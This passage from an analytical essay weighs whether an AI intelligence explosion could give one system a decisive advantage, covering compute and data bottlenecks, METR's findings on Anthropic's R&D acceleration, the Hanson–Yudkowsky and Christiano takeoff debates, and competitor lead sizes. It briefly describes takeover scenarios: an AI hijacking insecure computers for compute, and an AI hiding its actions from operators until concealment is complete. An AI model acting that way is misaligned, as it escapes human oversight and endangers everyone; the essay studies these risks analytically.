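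The median dates in these forecasts are also easy to misuse. On AXRP, Lifland put his median for automated coding at 2032 and his median for AI that outperforms top experts about three years later, yet his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. His forecasts for the coding date and for the gap both have long tails of very late outcomes, and the median of the sum of two such quantities is usually larger than the sum of their medians. For the same reason, adding the medians of T₁, T₂ and T₃ in the inequality for the whole scenario would probably make the attack look faster than the forecasts imply.

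## Checking the calculation against bottlenecks and current measurements

The growth equation can make T₁ short because it assumes that faster research needs only more AI researchers. Research also needs computing power for experiments and data to train on. Some of the work may need people for years, and training a large model takes months however good its designers are. Any of these could limit the pace after everything else had sped up. By November 2026 there was also evidence from inside one leading company about how much AI was already speeding up AI development, although the company kept most of the best evidence secret.

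### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it on a computer. If AI produces a hundred times as many ideas and the company has no more chips, most ideas will wait in a queue. How badly this slows research depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance through smaller or better-designed tests. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 1 or more, research effort can grow without limit as the amount of thinking grows, but if σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on it.

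The table shows how much research effort rises in a company where labour and computing power start out equally important and only labour grows.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000,000× | 2.00× | 1,000× | 250,000× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If a company can easily substitute computing power for employees, it should respond by buying far more computing power per employee, and these companies did. On this reading, σ is 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

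Their other model counts experiments instead of raw computing power, and assumes that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the biggest current training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. This model gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion on fixed hardware would then require each discovery to make the next one easier to find, even for a constant number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because people could then set off an explosion without AI.

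Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, and the figures for research computing are very rough. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The error wouldn't matter if the ratio were equally wrong every year, because the method relies on changes, but if the true ratio moved over time, the second model in particular could be badly off.

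The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that experiments can be small. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts what happens at full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests, and AI might keep getting better at such predictions. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but may learn little from them about what works in the largest ones. A ceiling also doesn't have to be low. The σ = 0.5 column stops at 2 because computing power starts with a weight of one half. If that weight were one tenth, the column would stop at 10, and a tenfold increase in research effort could be enough for a dangerous rise.

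### Training data

Language models learned mostly from internet text and examples written by experts. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace after 2028, and people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers get around these limits by having the model attempt a problem many times, checking the attempts by computer, and training the model on the ones that worked. Much of AI research also suits this method, because an AI can change some training code, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, by contrast, an AI may have to wait for cells to grow before it sees a result.

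A shortage of data might therefore keep some abilities from taking off without stopping others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could get better and better at optimizing its own training while its grasp of politics, factories or laboratory work improved at the old pace. Such a system would be far from able to defeat everybody on Earth. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover a method for learning from very few examples, which could help its other abilities catch up quickly.

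Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress was really better data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering rubbish out of internet text, may be possible only once. AI might help more with building new practice tasks.

### Work that only people can do

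Suppose AI does 90% of research instantly and people have to do the rest. Research then goes at most ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. An intelligence explosion can get past this limit only if the part left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that better software lets the same chips do more AI work and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. That share falls by μ (mu) percent when software quality, A, improves by 1%. If human work were the only limit, research would speed up in proportion to A^μ, and under the previous section's growth equation, progress would accelerate only if μ were above 1/r. With r at 1.39, every doubling of software quality would have to cut the human share by about 39%. Chan and colleagues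 know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold research back.

In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model how software progress, hardware progress and economic growth reinforce one another. Cunningham and colleagues use this framework to show that feedback loops too weak to accelerate alone can do so together. In a simple version the strengths add up, so a software loop of 0.7 would die out on its own, but economic loops worth another 0.4 would bring the total above 1 and growth would accelerate. Davidson and his co-authors found, as Chan and colleagues summarise it, that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resisted automation. The extra loops make an explosion more likely,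 but they run through sales, investment and chip factories, so they would do little for a takeoff that had to finish in weeks.

It is also hard to say which tasks these would be. Many researchers expected people to stay ahead longest at choosing what to try next. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. However, Chan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

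If AI is better at some tasks than others, it can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost only halves. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other step too. Some parts also have obvious limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

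### Training runs that take months

A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how short the generation time can be. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to lower that limit. A company can keep improving the same model after its main training run, or use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training.

The second way shortens each round but also makes its improvement smaller. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in nine days instead of ninety, or spend the full ninety days on a much better one, but it can't do both with the same chips. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either method can go. This bottleneck is a serious problem for a takeoff in hours or days, but a much weaker objection to one that takes a year, which leaves time for several full training runs and many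 smaller updates.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues combine these influences into one test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster even though the company added no more people or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmarks. The test multiplies three quantities:

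- **The return to research.** This is the r of the previous section. They set it to 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.
- **The extra research effort from one more index point.** This is the unknown.
- **The index points gained from better software.** They use 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so one more point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

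To see how far off this was, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude now made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. At 15% per point, it would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough, but was getting stronger.

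The 9% is probably too high as an average, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one part of research effort. But recent points may well have been worth more than earlier ones, and the 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already have passed it.

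Another of their formulas points to the opposite conclusion. Under it, the extra research effort per point is at most 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. At the top of that range, AI would have to take up half of all research spending for the extra effort to reach 15%, and at the bottom even the whole budget would fall just short. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much companies spend this way. With so little data, the test is more useful for showing what to measure than for judging whether an explosion is near.

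### What METR found at Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, working about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for this work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

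METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025.

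Much of the argument behind these conclusions is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on T₁, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can see that the scores rose, but they have to trust METR on what caused the rise and what might stop it.

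A doubled pace of progress may imply a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that speedup from the public version of the findings. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Overall progress comes partly from bigger computers, so for the overall pace to double, software progress must have become two to three times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise with the square of the software speedup, by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate to a factor of ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

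Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* computing did not explain the acceleration, but computing for experiments is a different input. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as much if that computing also doubles. After accounting for such purchases, he estimated AI's share of the acceleration at less than half. This matters for a hard takeoff because a company can't keep adding chips as fast as software can improve. To the extent that the present acceleration depends on extra chips, it is weaker evidence of what AI could do without them.

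Even a real doubling isn't an explosion, because a short T₁ needs the pace to rise again and again.

### Anthropic's figures and its threshold

Anthropic has also published figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, on the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but it doesn't measure how fast the work goes. If AI did 26% of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times as high. Doubling output would require AI to speed up the other 74% as well. The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides up the work and what it counts as high-level supervision, and the records behind it are inside the company. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and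 plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks are as easy to hand over as the early ones.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this does not mean that they did eight times as much research. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that if coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could at most double the output of code. So either the other work was not such a strict bottleneck, or much of the new code is of little use. Engineers might, for example, be testing many more ideas without a larger share of them proving good.

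In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra explains that to cross it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In a public report in August, the company had said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

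At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is therefore partly a forecast, by people with evidence nobody else can see, and should not count as a second measurement confirming METR's.

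### Telling a real acceleration from a better test score

Test scores can start rising faster for reasons that have little to do with faster research. A company may train its models on tasks that resemble the tests, or a single good idea may raise all the scores once. It helps to check whether the improvement also appears in measurements the company had less reason to target, and whether it continues.

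When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also produced mixed results. On three measures of capability, the data best fitted a trend two to three times as fast for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

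A single jump can also look like a lasting acceleration if only a few data points follow it. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes that reading harder to defend. People who see only the released models may therefore notice an acceleration late and have less time to respond.

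METR's other main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold rise each year, compared with about threefold at METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

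That is extremely fast, but in a self-sustaining acceleration the doubling time would keep shrinking. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had already put the pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow down in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate shows neither a slowdown nor a clear further acceleration. METR changed its set of tasks between the two estimates, so they aren't strictly comparable.

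Evidence from outside the benchmarks can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased, and this would have happened even if neither company's growth had sped up. Any average or combined index of AI progress can appear to accelerate for the same reason.

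People's impressions are even less reliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. METR also found that an AI agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is a good reason to distrust reports of fourfold or twelvefold gains. METR (2026) likewise cautions that the technical workers it surveyed have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities accurately.

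The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that gives some teams better AI than others, keeps their computing power the same, and compares how much they improve full-sized models. If each new generation of AI raised the teams' output by a larger percentage than the last, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would be getting stronger. If the gains appeared only on tasks with automatic scoring, the acceleration would be real but limited to those tasks. Present evidence suggests that progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up at Anthropic, by an uncertain amount, but doesn't show whether progress on less clearly defined abilities has sped up too.

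### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. The team invited 182 people, finding some through papers and conference workshops on related topics and others through personal contacts. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies or nonprofits. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, and an AI system classified some of the views.

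Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Computing power was mentioned as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. A couple of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but have trouble telling good ones from bad.

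Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers may know more, since they use the newest systems and see unreleased results. But they also work where belief in rapid progress is normal and commercially useful, and believers are more likely to take such jobs. Academics described the opposite pressure. One said that colleagues might treat anybody who raised the subject as a crackpot. Because the sample was so small and chosen in this way, the percentages can't represent the whole field.

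The interviews are also old by the standards of this subject. Some participants named developments that would change their minds, including AI completing 40-hour tasks and a tenfold boost to researchers. A year later, METR's tests had reached 27 hours and Anthropic's staff were claiming a twelvefold boost. Forecasts from the same summer look cautious too. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines better software with bigger training runs, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. METR's doubling at Anthropic, on a related measure, would already be a good part of that threefold increase.

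In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but it depends on each acceleration bringing on the next, which no public measurement has yet established.

In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, more than a decade later than Cotra's extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues list an essay he co-wrote in 2025 among the arguments that a lack of good data could hold AI back. Even so, a 20% chance within about two years is large for an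 event of this kind. A start in 2040 would not by itself make T₁ longer, since there would be far more chips by then.

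## Judging whether one system would leave all others behind

A very short T₁ would not be enough for one AI to destroy everyone else if several other AIs had made the same rise at the same time. The extreme scenario requires what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition. One AI would have to rise while everyone else stayed near today's level. If ten companies reached vastly superhuman AI in the same month, the first system to attack would face nine others of about its own strength, and some of them might defend people.

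The economist Robin Hanson, probably the most persistent critic of the scenario, thinks growth could become enormously fast but doubts that one system would get this far ahead. In a restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy to go through a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. But he expects the whole economy to speed up together, as firms trade with and copy from each other.

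### The tool company that never took over

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that repeatedly uses its tools to improve those same tools. It keeps nearly everything to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

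His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed something close to this in 1962. Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked that way for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

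Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Leads tend to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and small if competitors can see each other's work, share standards and buy from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry led to much less lopsided outcomes. Hanson attributed the smaller leads mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

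Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's mouse made programmers somewhat quicker, but it didn't give them better brains. Yudkowsky also pointed out that any number of people can use a good design, whereas an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

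### Chimpanzees and spare computers

Yudkowsky gave several arguments for a hard takeoff, and he thought it could happen even if only one of them was right. Apart from recursive self-improvement, he relied most on the small difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two species share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, but human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains. Evolution can't have added very much in that time, so he inferred that fairly small changes to a mind's design can bring enormous gains in ability. An AI project that found such changes first might leap past rivals whose systems had looked almost as good.

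In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that the two species were separated by a series of improvements, each leading to the next, rather than by a single missing part. For example, the ability to model other apes may have improved our ancestors' ability to model themselves. This makes the argument more believable, but it also makes a secret breakthrough less likely, since rivals have more chances to notice and copy a long series of improvements.

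Yudkowsky next considered unused hardware. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into badly protected computers across the internet and gains ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, those changes would take five years, and every later improvement would also run on all the captured machines. He compared this to adding more uranium to a pile, which can start a chain reaction.

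He also offered what he called a "pretty naive" argument that if an AI's intelligence explodes at all, it will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century. He saw no reason for the number of sequential operations needed to fall between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹, which would take a processor running at two billion operations a second about six days and 160 years respectively. But this assumes that processor speed determines how long the explosion takes. Experiments and training runs take weeks or months, which is within the range he thought unlikely.

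Hanson replied again in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a world of uploads. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he compared the scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot". In that scenario, a tiny team finds a powerful set of innovations, keeps them secret, and within days or months has an AI that is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at innovating. Hanson objected that sixty years of AI research had shown only modest gains from changes in high-level design, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware.

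Hanson argued that humans outdid chimpanzees and other primates mainly by sharing culture. A small difference in brains might have been enough to push our ancestors past a threshold, after which knowledge accumulated from one generation to the next. If he is right, AI may not have a similar jump ahead of it, because language models already start with much of what humans have written down. Muehlhauser, who used to run Yudkowsky's institute, considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics, but he agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than Hanson's confident one-line claims suggest.

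Yudkowsky's best reply to the point about sharing is that a group of minds can't do everything a bigger mind can, just as four chimpanzees can't do everything one human can. A thousand scientists who have read all the papers in a field between them have to exchange ideas through language, which is slow and conveys little at a time, while one mind that had read everything could connect the ideas directly. If so, trade and copying might never let a crowd of smaller AIs match a large one, though nobody has tested this at the scale that matters.

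The history of AI since 2008 supports each of them in part. The leading models were built with huge data centres, not by a lone genius, and competitors reproduced most advances within months, much as Hanson would have predicted. But one general system now writes software and proves theorems, whereas Hanson's view suggested a large market of specialized tools. His thousands of small insights may well exist inside such a model. If so, training found most of them automatically, and one company can keep them all in a single file, where anyone who steals the file gets them all.

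The surplus hardware available to an AI has also changed. A hijacked home computer is of little use to a leading model, which runs on specialized chips, mostly in large data centres. But the chips used to train a model can then run a great many copies of it, and a rival with a similar model and a similar number of chips can do the same.

### Would the economy change first?

Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI, and people will put it to use. The strongest system would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed. Its owner would face rivals with AI nearly as good, which would make a decisive advantage much harder to get. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky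 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

He proposed a way to tell who was right. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes about 23 years.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff can still be alarmingly fast. Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months. This easily meets his definition, yet output is sixteen times as high after seven and a half years. The warning may also come late. Growth of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in successive years doubles output in four years, and most people would notice little unusual until the third. Output could then double in the fifth year, and the takeoff would still be slow by his definition. If a working countermeasure took longer to build than those last two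 or three years, the takeoff would be too fast to respond to.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in an online chat that September. Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, so the economy would first double within a year when the AI consumed the solar system. He thought laws and habits would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when bureaucracy causes most of the delay.

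He also rejected the idea that a system nearly as advanced as another must have nearly as much impact. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. In his example of an AI takeover, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait, because its operators would catch it, while an AI that is sure it can hide everything can act. Its behaviour would change abruptly even if its ability to hide improved smoothly.

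Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, so it could pass over small changes that would have made them far more useful. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, so they should find such improvements early and in smaller steps. Yudkowsky quoted this reply and called it an argument from ignorance. He said it explains why AI might develop differently but doesn't show that it will, and that evolution's example shows such jumps are possible somewhere.

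So far, AI's abilities have mostly risen in the steps Christiano expected, with companies selling each new level as they reach it. But the economy had not begun anything like a four-year doubling by late 2026. That fits Yudkowsky's prediction, but it also fits Christiano's if the doubling is still to come. If software drives the rise in abilities, they could improve much faster than farms, factories and hospitals change.

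World output is also an imperfect guide to who is ahead. If three companies had equally strong systems and regulators kept all of them out of the economy, growth would look ordinary and nobody would have a decisive advantage. Or one company might own all the AI behind a four-year doubling of world output, and the world would then pass Christiano's test while still depending on a single system.

### What a three-month lead is worth

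In the growth models, software quality doubles about every 4.5 months at today's pace, so a developer three months ahead has software 2^(3/4.5) ≈ 1.6 times as good as its follower's. If progress becomes ten times as fast, quality doubles every 0.45 months, and the same three-month lead makes the leader's software 2^(3/0.45) ≈ 100 times as good.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the follower speeds up. The table starts with a three-month lead at today's pace.

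| What happens | Leader's software compared with the follower's | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 1.6× | 3 months |
| Both become ten times as fast at once | 1.6× | 9 days |
| The follower speeds up three months after the leader | 100× | 3 months |
| Only the leader speeds up, after three months | 100× | 30 months |
| Only the leader speeds up, after six months | 6,500× | 57 months |

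Both companies might speed up at once if the crucial methods leaked or if they could buy the same AI researchers from someone else. The third row is more plausible if each company has to build its own. The follower then stays within three months of the leader, but the gap in quality is enormous while the fast growth lasts. The follower catches up once the leader's software approaches a limit.

A sudden tenfold jump in pace exaggerates the effect. In the earlier 17-month example, where the pace rises gradually, a follower three months behind on the same curve ends up with software about one fourteenth as good as the leader's. If each round of improvement takes three months, that lead is one generation.

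A hundredfold lead in software mainly lets the leader do the same AI work with a hundredth of the chips, so its power also depends on how many chips it has. If it owned 1% of the world's chips, it would have about as much AI labour as everyone else put together. With 0.1%, it would have about a tenth as much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that 72% of global AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That sevenfold difference in hardware is much larger than today's 1.6-fold gain from three months of software progress.

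Power also depends on factories, weapons, electricity and the obedience of other people. A defender may need far less ability than an attacker, for example if disconnecting a data centre is enough. But the ratio can also understate the danger. If Yudkowsky is right about concealment, a system just good enough to hide everything could have a huge advantage over one that is nearly good enough, even though their software differs by much less than a factor of 1.6.

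### How close the competitors are

In late 2026 the top three developers were close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This tied it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes the three companies as taking turns at the top.

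Open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, show how far the leaders are from everyone else. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

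These lags keep changing. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the company was about 52 days behind.

The choice of test matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index. If the whole gap came from software, Cunningham and colleagues' conversion of 4.5 points per doubling would make the closed models' software about 3.4 times as efficient. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on Epoch's cybersecurity index, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The longer lag is more worrying for this scenario because an AI would need cybersecurity skills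 to seize computers or disable its rivals.

Kimi did much better on another measure, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which scored it at 55, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Scores on public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the test questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

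The lag has also varied over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024 and later fell to between two and three and a half months. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

How much protection this gives depends on T₁. If the leader's rise takes a year and a follower is three months behind on the same path, the follower is nine months into its own rise when the leader finishes. It may be much weaker than the leader, but it is far above today's level. If the rise takes three days, the follower has not even started when the leader finishes. The closeness of today's developers is therefore good evidence against one system leaving everyone behind over a year or two, but it provides very little evidence about a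 takeoff in hours.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The public gap equals the true gap only if leader and follower wait equally long before releasing a model. Suppose the leader tests a model internally for four months and the follower for one. A public gap of three months then means a true gap of 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. If the leader waits less time than the follower, the public gap overstates its lead.

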